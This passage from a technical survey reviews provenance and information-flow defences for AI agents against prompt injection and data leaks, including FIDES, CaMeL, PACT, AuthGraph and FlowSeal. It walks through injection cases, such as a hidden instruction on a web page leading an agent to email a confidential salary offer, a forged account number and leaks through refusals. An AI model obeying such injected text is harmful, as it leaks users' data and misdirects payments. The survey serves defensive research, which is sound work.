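| A's response arrives and asks for a command | 2 |
| The thread starts A's command | 2 |

The command inherits label 2, and AgentLoupe attributes the payment to the laptop comparison. A wrong label is worse than a missing one here because the log contains no sign of the error.

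If A and B use different connections, A's response arrives on a connection with label 1, and AgentLoupe could put that label back on the thread. Bao and colleagues don't describe this step, and their rule against replacing a newer label with an older one might prevent it. Restoring the label would also fail if A then waited for the user's approval, because B could take over the thread before A's command started.

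Tracking the program's own asynchronous tasks is more reliable. OpenTelemetry's eBPF tool, OBI, does this for ordinary web services. OpenTelemetry's *Trace context association in OBI* explains that, for Python, the tool tracks which asynchronous task is running and which new tasks it creates. MPI does something similar when it follows the variable that changes as a program switches tasks. But the monitor needs special code for each language, and support has limits. For Go, OpenTelemetry's *Distributed traces with OBI* gives a maximum of six nested levels of goroutines, Go's lightweight threads.

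### Giving each task its own processes

Developers can avoid much of this ambiguity by running each task in a separate group of processes. In *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran each agent session in its own container, which isolates a group of processes from the rest of the computer. They gave each container its own monitor and log. In ten trials with three sessions at a time, they recorded 8,240 events and found none in the wrong session's log.

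That result concerns sessions, but a container for each task should separate tasks equally well. King and colleagues exclude agents that run directly on a shared computer, agents built into desktop programs, and long-running agents that started before the monitor. An always-on personal agent could easily fall into the last group. Containers are also slow to start. In AgentCgroup's measurements, starting the container and the agent took 31% to 48% of the total time for a programming task.

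A control group, or cgroup, is a lighter alternative. It is a set of processes that the kernel manages together, and new processes join their parent's group by default. Zheng and colleagues' AgentCgroup puts each shell command in a temporary group of its own, without changing the agent. It does this to limit memory and processor use, but the groups could also support attribution. If the agent software saved the group's name with the call and task identifiers, an investigator could connect every process in the group to the task without comparing times or arguments.

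FLOWSH runs each shell command in its own sandbox and control group, and treats every file or connection that any process in the group opens as an input to the command. This takes 412 to 982 ms per command, compared with 61 to 78 ms in a permissive sandbox. FLOWSH also stops all of a command's processes when the command ends, which keeps the command's boundary clear but prevents the agent from leaving a server running for later steps. In one set of 267 runs, 21 failed for this reason.

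If background processes are allowed to keep running, the software has to keep track of them. *MemMux* (2026), a system for running many coding agents in parallel, records the identifiers of each task's processes while the task runs, so it can flag any that detach from their parents and leave the agent's process tree. An agent's own job identifiers are a poor substitute for these process identifiers. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested three coding agents in *Ring-0 by Default* and found that a job identifier refers to a wrapper around the process, so a job can keep running after the agent reports that the job has stopped.

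Control groups don't capture delayed jobs either. The scheduler starts the salary script outside the control group of the command that created it. The tracker therefore still needs a label on the script file that links the file to the original call and its task.

Some effects happen on other computers. If the agent pays the supplier through a remote tool server, the local kernel can record the connection but not what the server does with the request, so the server has to supply that part of the record.

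The kernel's records are most informative about what the script does. If the process opens one confidential file, the salary offer, and makes one connection, that is the only confidential file it could have sent. The records are much less informative about why the script exists. AgentLoupe can trace the script to an exchange with the model, but not to any particular one of the 12 texts in the model's context.

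## Labelling data and checking tool calls before they run

The records described so far would help an investigator find out how the salary offer left the company, but only after someone outside has it. If the software records where each text came from as it enters the context, it can also use that information before a call runs. Information-flow control does this by labelling each piece of data and anything the agent derives from it, then refusing a call if the labels on the data behind it break a rule.

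### Labels and how they combine

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) set out the theory. Each value belongs to a security class, and information may flow from one class to another only if the order among the classes permits it. Labels for agents usually have two parts, confidentiality and integrity, which *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) connects to two other models from the 1970s. Confidentiality (the Bell–LaPadula model) concerns who may see the data. Integrity (the Biba model) concerns how trustworthy the data is, and untrusted data may not influence an action that needs trusted inputs.

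Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, start with two levels of each:

$$\mathbf{T} \sqsubseteq \mathbf{U}, \qquad \mathbf{L} \sqsubseteq \mathbf{H}$$

The label **T** means trusted, **U** untrusted, **L** public (low confidentiality) and **H** secret (high confidentiality). The symbol $\sqsubseteq$ means the label on the right is at least as restrictive as the one on the left. Data may flow only from left to right, so secret text may not go into a public post.

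When the agent derives something from two pieces of data, the result gets their join, written $\sqcup$. This is the least restrictive label that is still at least as restrictive as both. Joining trusted with untrusted gives untrusted, and joining public with secret gives secret. For full labels, the software joins each part separately:

$$(\mathbf{T}, \mathbf{H}) \sqcup (\mathbf{U}, \mathbf{L}) = (\mathbf{U}, \mathbf{H})$$

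A memo based on a confidential company file and a public web page is therefore labelled both untrusted and secret, which is stricter than the label on either source. The rule must be this strict because the memo might repeat the secret from the file or be influenced by an instruction on the page, and the software can't tell whether either has happened. Neither source's label is above the other in the order, but the two labels still have a join. A lattice is an order in which every pair of elements has a join and a greatest lower bound, though these systems rarely need the lower bound.

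Besides "public" and "secret", Costa and colleagues use labels that list the people who may read a document. If Ann, Ben and Cleo may read one document, and Ben, Cleo and Dev may read another, only Ben and Cleo may read a text derived from both. The join is the intersection of the two sets, as it was for two memory notes with different permitted tasks. An integrity label can list everyone who may have written part of the data. The join is then the union, since anyone who contributed to either source may have contributed to the result.

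### FIDES: labelling the context

Costa and colleagues, a team at Microsoft, built these labels into an agent called FIDES. It has a planner, which receives each message and decides whether to query the model, make a tool call or finish. In the simplest version, the planner keeps one label $\ell$ for everything in the context. When a message $m$ with label $\lambda(m)$ arrives, the planner updates the context label:

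$$\ell \leftarrow \ell \sqcup \lambda(m)$$

The label can rise during a run, but it can never fall. Everything the model writes gets the label of the context it was reading, and a call to a tool $f$ passes that label on to each of its arguments:

$$f^{\ell}[a_1^{\ell}, \ldots, a_n^{\ell}]$$

Before making the call, the software compares these labels with the tool's policy. Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. A tool with serious consequences, such as one that makes payments, may run only if the call and its arguments are trusted. A tool that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read the data. The second, a confidentiality policy, would limit what an email could contain, but it would not stop an injected instruction from triggering one.

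The result of a tool call gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. Untrusted text therefore stays untrusted if the agent saves it and reopens it later.

For integrity, this scheme covers control influence as well as content flow. Any untrusted text in the context makes a payment call untrusted, even if none of that text appears in the call. The guarantee for secrets is weaker. FIDES controls the data that goes into a call, but someone who can see which calls the agent makes, and in what order, may still infer something about the secrets it has read. Costa and colleagues accept this because preventing it would essentially require banning publicly visible calls once the agent has read a secret.

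A single label soon becomes too restrictive, so the full version of FIDES keeps some data out of the context. If a tool result has a more restrictive label than the context, the planner stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. Suppose the user asks for a summary of three emails, to be sent to a colleague:

1. The agent fetches the emails, and their text goes into a variable.
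2. A separate model with no tools, called the quarantined model, summarizes the text into another variable.
3. The main model requests a message to the colleague and gives the name of the summary as the body. The software inserts the text as it makes the call.

The main model has read nothing untrusted, so everything in the call except the body is trusted. A policy can allow an untrusted body if the recipient is trusted. An instruction hidden in one of the emails could still corrupt the summary, but it could not make the main model request another call.

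Sometimes the main model's next step depends on the content of a text. The main model can have the quarantined model return a yes-or-no answer, for example on whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can record in the label that the answer is only one bit, and a policy may accept it because one bit can't carry an instruction. If the next step requires the full text, the main model can open the variable, but this raises the context label for the rest of the run.

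### What the checks prevent and what they cost

Researchers usually test these systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. It has 97 ordinary user tasks and can hide injected instructions in the data the agent reads. It then checks whether the agent did what the user wanted and whether it did what the attacker wanted. Costa and colleagues ran it with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

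| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Bank | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, with checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

The percentages are the share of tasks completed when there was no attack, and the injection counts exclude cases that the researchers judged harmless or wrongly scored. Averaged over the four environments, the checks cut the basic agent's completion rate from 84% to 42%. FIDES with checks reached 50%, so hiding data recovered only a small part of the loss. A stronger model helps, since much of the difficulty lies in using variables correctly. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES's lead over the basic agent with checks grew from 8 points to 16, though both models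 are now old.

Some of the tasks fail because they require behavior the policy is designed to block. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also what an attacker wants it to do.

The zeros also need some caution, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack uses it. Nobody deploying a real agent has a list of the fields attacks will use, and an attack through a field wrongly marked as trusted would pass the check.

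### CaMeL and SPA: planning before reading

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents CaMeL, which also has a main model and a quarantined one but fixes the plan in advance. As Girrens and Wang describe it, the main model turns the user's request into a program before the agent has read any outside data. The program runs without showing the main model any of the values it produces. Each value carries "capabilities", which record where it came from and who may receive it, and each tool has its own policy about these capabilities.

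In the running example, the program would read the company records and make the payment, then pass the five web pages to the quarantined model for a comparison. No line in the program would email the salary offer, and page 4 couldn't add a line that did. The capabilities also serve as a provenance record because they include the source of each value, not just whether it is trusted.

CaMeL makes an agent less flexible. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, a follow-up to FIDES, that a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return. The agent therefore cannot handle a request to do whatever is due today on a to-do list, because the steps are unknown until it reads the list. Kolluri and colleagues report that FIDES, CaMeL and similar systems reduce task completion by up to 30% on AgentDojo. CaMeL's protection also depends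 on somebody writing a correct policy for each tool.

A fixed plan can still use a bad value. Girrens and Wang give the example of a user who asks an agent on Monday to fetch an invoice and keep the details, and on Tuesday to pay it. If an attacker has put a different bank account on the invoice, the agent will follow the plan correctly but send the money to the wrong account.

Their system, SPA, writes a complete plan for each request, then checks the labels along every path through the plan before any tool runs. It also handles control influence inside the plan, so a step that runs only when an untrusted value meets a condition counts as untrusted too. SPA stores the results of each request with their labels. When planning a later request, the model gets only a description of each stored result, and SPA retrieves the value with its original label during execution. On Tuesday, the account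 number would still be untrusted, and SPA would reject the payment.

On AgentDojo, with the small model GPT-5.4 nano, SPA completed 53.0% of tasks without label checks and 29.0% with them. Only 4 of 949 attacks succeeded without the checks, and none did with them. Planning first had already stopped nearly all the attacks, so the checks added very little security while lowering task completion by 24 points. AgentDojo isn't a fair test of the checks, because its attacks mostly try to make the agent do something extra and rarely try to corrupt a value like the account number. Still, the results suggest that a developer who fears only hijacked plans could manage without the stricter checks.

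### One label for the session or one for each task

On 20 May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an agent that sorts public bug reports. One report contains an instruction to open a file of passwords and post its contents as a comment. Even if the model follows the instruction, FIDES blocks the comment, because the run now contains private data and the comment tool accepts only public data.

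The software compares each call with the combined label of everything the model has read so far in the run. Microsoft acknowledges that this can be too cautious, since one untrusted report makes the rest of the run untrusted unless the developer removes it. The release treats any tool without a label as trusted and public, so a developer who forgets a label weakens the protection and gets no warning.

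A single context label causes more problems when an agent has several tasks. Suppose the company in the running example wrote its own records and the candidate's files, so they are all trusted and secret, (**T**, **H**). The web pages are untrusted and public, (**U**, **L**). After the agent reads the four company records, the context label is (**T**, **H**). The first web page for task B raises the label to (**U**, **H**), and it stays there. When the agent then tries to pay the supplier, the software blocks the payment, even though it depended only on company records.

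It also refuses the email, correctly, but for a reason that applies equally to the payment. It allows the other two actions, assuming the agent may save files under any label, but gives the files misleading labels. The laptop report is labelled secret although it comes from public pages, and the draft reply is labelled untrusted although no web page influenced it. If the agent opens the draft next week to send it, the label carries over to that session and can block it too.

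FIDES could avoid some of this by hiding the web pages in variables. But in Costa and colleagues' tests, it hid only untrusted data, not secret data. The salary offer would still raise the context label to secret, so the agent couldn't post the laptop report publicly.

The alternative is to keep a label for each task. With $\lambda(m)$ as the label of a new message, the two rules are:

$$\text{one label:} \quad \ell \leftarrow \ell \sqcup \lambda(m)$$

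$$\text{one per task:} \quad \ell_i \leftarrow \ell_i \sqcup \lambda(m) \ \text{ if } m \text{ enters the context of task } i$$

In the per-task rule, a message leaves the labels of all other tasks unchanged. This rule is an illustration that combines the update from FIDES with the separate contexts discussed earlier, and it needs both. If all three tasks shared a context, the model would still read page 4 before making the payment, so a "trusted" label on task A could be wrong.

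| Action | One label for the session | One label for each task |
|---|---|---|
| Payment (A) | (**U**, **H**), refused | (**T**, **H**), allowed |
| Laptop report (B) | (**U**, **H**) | (**U**, **L**) |
| Draft reply (C) | (**U**, **H**) | (**T**, **H**) |
| Email with the salary offer (sent during B) | (**U**, **H**), refused | (**U**, **H**) once the offer enters B, refused |

The last row depends on checking transfers. When an item $x$ moves into task $i$, its label has to come with it:

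$$\ell_i \leftarrow \ell_i \sqcup \lambda(x)$$

A file keeps its label. A summary the model wrote during task $j$ gets the whole label $\ell_j$, since any text in that context may have shaped it. If the software passed the salary offer to task B without its label, B would still look public, and a tool that checks only confidentiality would send the email.

The software should run the check before the transfer, because the receiving task's label can't become less restrictive afterwards. Moving the offer into B would make the laptop report secret, even if the agent never used the offer. Moving a laptop price from B into A would make the payment untrusted. The software can refuse such a transfer, ask the user, or pass the item as a variable that the model doesn't read.

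Published systems come close to this design. Asbestos gave each user's event process its own label. SPA carries labels from one request to the next, but it handles requests one at a time. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) applies the transfer rule to sub-agents. A sub-agent's result arrives sealed with its label, and the parent's label rises only if the parent opens the result. Unlike a quarantined model, the sub-agent may also use tools, because the checks limit its calls once it has read something untrusted.

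### When labels spread to everything

The standard objection to information-flow control is that labels only accumulate, so after enough work everything is labelled untrusted and secret, and the agent isn't allowed to do anything useful. Researchers call this label creep. It is over-tainting, and it comes from assuming that every output depends on everything in the context, which also produced the 48 links in the running example. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists precise tracking of labels through a language model as a remaining challenge.

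Giving each task or agent its own narrower context keeps a label from reaching unrelated work. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Gregory, Domico and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this can help by simulating tasks of up to 20 connected tool calls, divided among several agents, without running any language model. It defines harm as the share of calls that either introduced a sensitive label or ran while one applied.

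Labels spread less when there were more agents, when a few agents held all the sensitive tools, and when agents were connected directly. In a star, where all messages pass through a central coordinator, labels spread more than the task required because every agent that relays a message picks up its label. A main agent that collects results from its sub-agents has the same weakness. But direct connections take a lot of work to monitor, since five agents that can all talk to one another have 10 links between them and twenty have 190.

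Many calls still had a sensitive label even in the ideal arrangement, which linked two calls directly when and only when one needed the other's output. Some tasks combine secret or untrusted data with other work however the contexts are divided.

**Regenerating the answer.** Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for the messages that influenced a model's answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone, so the new answer needs only their labels. Finding the right messages is the hard part. According to *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025), even the optimized version takes 16 to 64 extra model calls for a lattice with four to six levels.

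Zhong and colleagues' system, RTBAS, uses a screener to predict which parts of the context matter for the next step. The screener is either a second language model or a small neural network that uses attention scores, which estimate how strongly each part of the input affects the output. RTBAS joins the labels of the chosen parts and deletes everything whose label the join doesn't cover. The model then uses what remains to choose its next tool call. If the resulting label breaks the tool's policy, RTBAS asks the user before running the call.

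For the supplier's payment, a good screener would select the company records, which are labelled (**T**, **H**). RTBAS would then delete the five web pages and allow the payment. The candidate's files would stay because they have the same label as the company records. This would reduce the payment's possible causes from 12 to 7. The reduction is certain because deleted text can't influence the call.

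Deletion also makes the screener's mistakes less dangerous. Suppose the agent was about to send the email, and the screener overlooked page 4 and selected only trusted text. RTBAS would delete page 4 along with the other web pages, and the model would then have no reason to send the email. A wrong choice can remove something the task needs or cause an unnecessary question, but it can't give an action a cleaner label than the text the model read.

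On AgentDojo, again with GPT-4o, RTBAS stopped every attack that broke its policy. One attack got through in text labelled as trusted, which no system of this kind would catch. Without attacks, task completion fell by 10% with the language-model screener and 7.4% with the attention-based one. Most of the drop came from the Slack tasks, where completion fell to 22% and 33% respectively because many of them involve acting on untrusted websites. RTBAS roughly doubled the cost and time of the banking tasks, from 1.5 cents and 4.4 seconds to about 3 cents and 9 seconds.

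*Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into a tool call and keeps only their labels. With an agent built on the small model Qwen3-8B, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, with an episode miss rate of 3.9%. Unlike a wrong choice in RTBAS, each miss causes under-tainting, meaning that the call goes ahead with a label that isn't strict enough.

**Checking whether a call reveals the secret.** A call made after the agent has read a secret may not reveal it. Lifting the restriction on a call that doesn't reveal the secret is called declassification. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) describe FlowSeal, a system in which a second model makes this decision. They consider an outsider who persuades an agent to reveal someone's private data without using hidden instructions.

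In one attack, the outsider shares a page of true and false statements about a person's health and asks the agent to delete the false ones. The agent writes nothing secret, but it reveals which statements are true by leaving them in place, which is another example of control influence. A defence that relied on careful instructions to the model leaked 75.6% of the sensitive items under this attack.

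FlowSeal's check runs in ordinary code outside the agent's context, so the outsider's messages can't change it. The code tracks which private records the agent has read. It stops every outgoing call to a recipient who lacks permission and passes the proposed content and the records to the second model. That model receives none of the conversation and returns only "safe" or "blocked". Leakage under the deletion attack fell to 2.3%. In a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, leakage was zero, compared with 34.7% under another defence.

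Shim and colleagues also tested FlowSeal with the second model replaced by a rule that blocked every unknown recipient. Leakage stayed low, but the agent completed none of its harmless tasks. With the second model, it completed 72.4% of them, close to the 75.9% completed with the best other defence. FlowSeal uses the labels to determine when to consult the second model, but it relies on that language model to judge what counts as a leak. Shim and colleagues' proof of confidentiality makes an explicit exception for that model's errors. FlowSeal added about 2 cents and 2 seconds per run.

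FlowSeal was also too cautious. When the owner of the data was willing to consent, it disclosed the requested items only 32.7% of the time, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences, partly because the agent asked for consent less often.

**Asking the user.** Most of these systems ask the user when a check fails, but people who see too many requests start approving them without thinking. Kolluri and colleagues therefore propose counting the approvals an agent needs. On AgentDojo, with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential call needed 48.2 approvals for the tasks it completed. Using one label for the whole context reduced this to 32.4, and FIDES reduced it to 18.8. Many products already require people to approve such calls, so even the crude single label is an improvement by this measure. The counts assume that users always answer correctly, and no users took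 part in the test.

The agent Prudentia tells its model about the labels and policies so that the model can plan around them. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 user approvals, compared with 36.8 for FIDES. Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a text, after which it treats that text as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs for the agent, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten calls.

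Endorsing data takes more judgment from the user than approving a tool call. In the running example, the agent might ask the user to endorse the five laptop pages, and the user would probably agree because the instruction on page 4 is hidden. The context would then count as trusted. The policy in Kolluri and colleagues' tests lets a tool send data out if the decision was made in a trusted context or if the recipients are allowed to read the data, so the agent could send the email with the salary offer without asking the user again. A request to approve the email itself would be much easier to answer correctly, especially if it showed the outside address and listed the salary offer among the texts in the context.

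## Tracing each argument of a tool call to its source

A request to approve the leaked email should show the address and the salary offer separately, because they are separate arguments of the call and come from different sources. A check that gives one verdict on the whole call can't account for that difference. If the user asks for a summary of a web page by email, the body should come from the page, but the recipient should not. In the running example, web text belongs in the laptop report, but it should not determine which account receives the supplier's payment.

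Fan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security*, turn this into a short proof. They compare two calls to the same email tool:

$$W:\ \text{recipient} \leftarrow \text{user},\quad \text{body} \leftarrow \text{web page}$$

$$A:\ \text{recipient} \leftarrow \text{web page},\quad \text{body} \leftarrow \text{web page}$$

The user asked for $W$, but $A$ is an attack. A rule applied to the call as a whole can't separate them, because it either refuses every email influenced by a web page, which stops both, or tolerates such influence, which lets both through.

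Fan and colleagues group FIDES and CaMeL with systems that evaluate each tool call as a whole. This is only partly fair, because FIDES labels every argument and CaMeL records the source of every value. But once the model has read an untrusted page, FIDES gives a recipient that the user dictated the same "untrusted" label as text from the page.

### Giving each argument a role

PACT, the monitor that Fan and colleagues built, gives each tool a contract that assigns a role to each of its arguments, based on what the argument can determine.

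| Role | Examples | Least trusted origin allowed by default |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Recipient, bank account, web address | The user |
| Command | Shell command, change to a database | The user or a trusted constant, depending on the tool |
| Credential | Password, access key | A trusted constant |
| Content | Email body, summary, report | Anything, including a web page |
| Selector | File identifier, search filter | Depends on the tool |
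| Control | A setting such as "overwrite" | A cautious default |

Targets, commands and credentials are authority-bearing, meaning they determine where the agent directs its power or what operation it carries out. An argument's name is not enough to identify its role, because "query" is content in a web search but a command in a tool that can change a database.

PACT also attaches a tag to every value $v$:

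$$\pi(v) = \langle \mathcal{O}(v),\ \tau(v),\ \mathcal{B}(v) \rangle$$

Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of sources that contributed to the value, $\tau$ is the value's trust level and $\mathcal{B}$ lists any outstanding checks. From highest to lowest, the trust levels are trusted constants, the user, tool output and external text. When the agent combines two values, the result keeps all the sources and outstanding checks of both and takes the lower trust level. Before a call runs, each argument must meet the minimum trust level for its role, have no source on the contract's forbidden list and have no outstanding checks.

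Keeping the full set of sources prevents text from losing its original source when it passes through a tool. If a tool reformats text from a web page and the agent passes the result to another tool, $\mathcal{O}$ still includes the web page, even though the text is now tool output. When Fan and colleagues removed this record of earlier steps in a controlled test, the share of attacks that PACT stopped fell from 100% to 80%.

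By default, PACT treats retrieved files as external text and doesn't let external text supply a target, such as the account number for the supplier's payment. It would therefore refuse an account number that the agent read in a company record. To allow it, a developer can mark the records tool as trusted. The most detailed kind of contract also allows certificates. For example, a trusted program could look up the account in a list of approved suppliers and certify it for this one role. The certificate waives only the requirement that failed, and the value keeps its original sources.

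Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 small scenarios, with the correct origin of every value supplied. It allowed all 9 harmless calls and stopped all 8 attacks. Their version of CaMeL also stopped the attacks but blocked 6 harmless calls, and their version of FIDES blocked 3 harmless calls and missed 5 attacks. They then ran AgentDojo, where PACT had to infer roles and origins itself.

| Model | Successful attacks without a defence, out of 27 | Tasks completed without a defence | With CaMeL | With PACT |
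|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 2 | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% |
| Qwen-plus | 3 | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% |
| Qwen-max | 1 | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 1 | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 3 | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% |

In the paper's table of results, no attack succeeded against PACT on any of the five models, although the paper's text implies one success each on Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus. The security benefit is hard to measure because so few attacks worked on the undefended agents. PACT more clearly outperforms CaMeL in completed tasks, by 7 to 16 points. The check takes less than 0.3 ms in 99% of cases, though inferring an origin can require a model call.

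PACT depends heavily on correct roles. In another controlled test, it still stopped 88% of attacks when half the arguments had random wrong roles, but only 40% when every target was wrongly marked as content. A consistent mistake in a developer's contracts would therefore do more damage than scattered errors.

### Comparing the call with what the request allows

PACT attaches its contracts to tools, so the same rules apply whatever the user asks for. AuthGraph writes new rules for each request. It builds two graphs and compares them (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026, *Aligning Provenance with Authorization*).

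The authorization graph sets out what the request permits. As in CaMeL, a planner model writes it before seeing any outside data, using only the user's request and the list of tools. The graph lists the expected calls in order and the permitted source of each important argument, such as the user's words or the results of a particular tool. For the supplier's payment, the planner could require the account number to come from the company-records tool, a source PACT would reject by default.

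A second model builds the other graph from the agent's actual run. The graph records the user's input, the tool results, the agent's decisions and the reasoning that connects them. The model reads everything the agent read, so a hidden instruction may mislead it too. To reach its verdict, AuthGraph therefore uses only the sequence of tool calls and their arguments from this graph, and ignores its record of what influenced what. It looks for the source of each argument's value in the original tool results.

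In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to book a flight and a hotel. A hotel listing contains a false flight code and tells the agent to use it. The plan includes the booking tool, so the call would pass a check on tool names. But the plan requires the flight code to come from the flight search, and the false code appears only in the hotel results.

AuthGraph makes three checks:

1. If the agent has finished the plan and calls a tool that the plan never authorised, AuthGraph refuses.
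2. If the agent calls an unexpected tool earlier, a model judges whether this is a harmless extra step.
3. If the tool is authorised, AuthGraph checks the sources of its arguments.

The planner can't fully plan some requests in advance, such as "reply to the urgent emails". It marks the step where it needs more information and lists the tools that later steps may use. After reading the tool result, it extends the plan using only those tools. The planner is no longer fully isolated, because the result is untrusted text.

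The researchers tested AuthGraph on AgentDojo and on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks.

| Benchmark and model | Successful attacks, without → with AuthGraph | Tasks completed without an attack, without → with AuthGraph |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 40% → 1% | 79% → 76% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 17% → 1% | 73% → 69% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen-2.5-70B | 15% → 2% | 69% → 63% |
| AgentDojo, DeepSeek-r1-70B | 31% → 3% | 65% → 62% |
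| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 39% → 2% | 53% → 51% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o-mini | 52% → 2% | 50% → 37% |

These models are all old, but the attacks worked often enough to make this a stronger test than PACT's. Without the check on argument sources, 18% of attacks on GPT-4o in AgentDojo succeeded, so that check clearly adds protection beyond the checks on tools. AuthGraph took 1.87 times as long as the undefended agent and used 4.23 times as many tokens.

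The results exclude cases in which the user told the agent to trust a source that an attacker had altered. For example, a user asks the agent to invite Alice using the details in a file, but the file contains the attacker's address. Wang and colleagues argue that the agent has stayed within its authority because the user chose to rely on the file. Users delegate trust in this way in about 40% of the AgentDyn tasks, although the researchers found only 2 missed attacks of this kind in 60 samples. The exclusion matters for payments, where the source the user named can be a forged invoice with a false account number.

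### Learning what normal calls look like

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis and colleagues, 2026) records where arguments came from in earlier runs, then looks for calls that break the pattern, without needing handwritten contracts or a plan. It has the model report each argument's source and whether the model copied, derived or generated the value. Since these are self-reports, the software also searches for the value in the earlier tool results. This search can catch an address that the model attributed to the user but that appears in a stranger's email.

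Each call then goes through up to three stages. First, a classifier allows it, blocks it or marks it as unclear, using 17 features such as the share of arguments that came from untrusted sources. A second version uses combinations of simple rules instead. Next, the software checks unclear calls against a list of values seen in earlier legitimate runs, such as known recipients. This stage allows a call if the value is on the list and the software can verify a trusted source for it. Finally, a language model judges the remaining calls against the user's request.

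A list of approved values can't do this alone, as one of the paper's examples shows. In some AgentDojo tasks the user wants to email Lily, while in others a hidden instruction tells the agent to email her. A list that includes her address lets the attack succeed, but leaving it out blocks the legitimate email. Agent-Sentry passes the injected call to its judge, which detects that the user never asked for an email.

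Sequeira and colleagues tested Agent-Sentry by replaying recorded runs of seven simulated agents, driven by models such as Qwen 3.5-35B and GPT-4o-mini. On their own set of 5,380 runs, it blocked 96.8% of the successful injections and allowed 96.4% of the harmless runs. Only 3.1% of decisions reached the judge, so the average delay was about 0.07 seconds per run.

On the original AgentDojo and AgentDyn tasks, the rules blocked a reported 94.3% of injections and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs, but they were tested on the same runs they were fitted to. On separate test runs, the rules blocked 93.2% of injections and allowed 87.1% of harmless runs, while the trained classifier blocked 91.2% and allowed only 69.1%. An agent doing a new kind of work may therefore face many wrong refusals until the system has data from enough normal runs.

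### Mistakes without an attacker

An argument can also have a bad source when nobody is attacking the agent. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to request $30 from Daniel. The agent might send him money instead, or use the right tool but enter $300. The paper's system, ProvenanceGuard, looks for evidence for the call in the user's request, the tool descriptions and the results of earlier calls.

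ProvenanceGuard checks only calls that change something, in three stages. A model first checks whether the tool suits the step the agent says it is working on. It then looks for evidence for each argument that ought to have a source, such as a recipient or an amount. Text the agent is meant to write itself, such as an email body, is exempt. The last stage checks whether the evidence supports a different action equally well. If a user says only "handle it" about a payment request, the agent could pay, decline or ask, so ProvenanceGuard stops a payment and asks the user.

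The evaluation of ProvenanceGuard used 11 models as the checker, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. It compared ProvenanceGuard with simply asking the same model whether the call was right.

| Measure | Single question | ProvenanceGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Wrong runs missed, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Correct runs interrupted, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
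| Successful runs interrupted, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The first row's result is strong partly because the researchers chose cases with vague or incomplete requests, which the last stage is designed to catch. On the four commercial models they priced, ProvenanceGuard cost about 1.1 cents per case, versus 0.3 cents for the single question. It took 2.9 seconds on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 7.5 seconds on a local Qwen model.

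None of these tests involved prompt injection, so there is no attack success rate. ProvenanceGuard is clearly weak against injection because it accepts any earlier tool result as evidence, so the address on page 4 would count as a source for the leaked email's recipient. The check on the tool might not help either, because it relies on the agent's own statement of what it is trying to do.

### What a refusal gives away

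A log of only successful calls omits the refusals an agent receives, which can also influence what it does. Suppose the agent tries to open the salary offer during the laptop comparison, and the software replies "access denied: salary offer". The agent hasn't read the offer, but it now knows that the company has prepared one. It could reveal this in an email even if none of the email's text came from a file.

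Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, calls this kind of leak causality laundering. The paper's Agentic Reference Monitor (ARM) adds every refused call to the provenance graph and draws an edge from it to the next call to mark possible control influence. If ARM finds such an edge, it refuses the later call too.

ARM also gives a call the lowest trust level among all the data that led to it, including data from several steps earlier. It can assign different levels to the fields of one result, such as a contact record whose name comes from the company and whose email address comes from a stranger. A developer has to supply the field levels; otherwise, every field gets the level of the whole record.

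Chinaei tested ARM on three constructed scenarios: a leak through a refusal, untrusted text that passes through a formatting tool, and a contact record with an untrusted address. ARM stopped all three, while a simple check that accepted any value from the agent's history missed them all. ARM added less than 1 ms per call. The tests used no language model or benchmark, so they don't provide a general attack success rate or task completion rate. The scenarios show that the graph can represent these attacks, but they don't measure how often ARM would block useful work.

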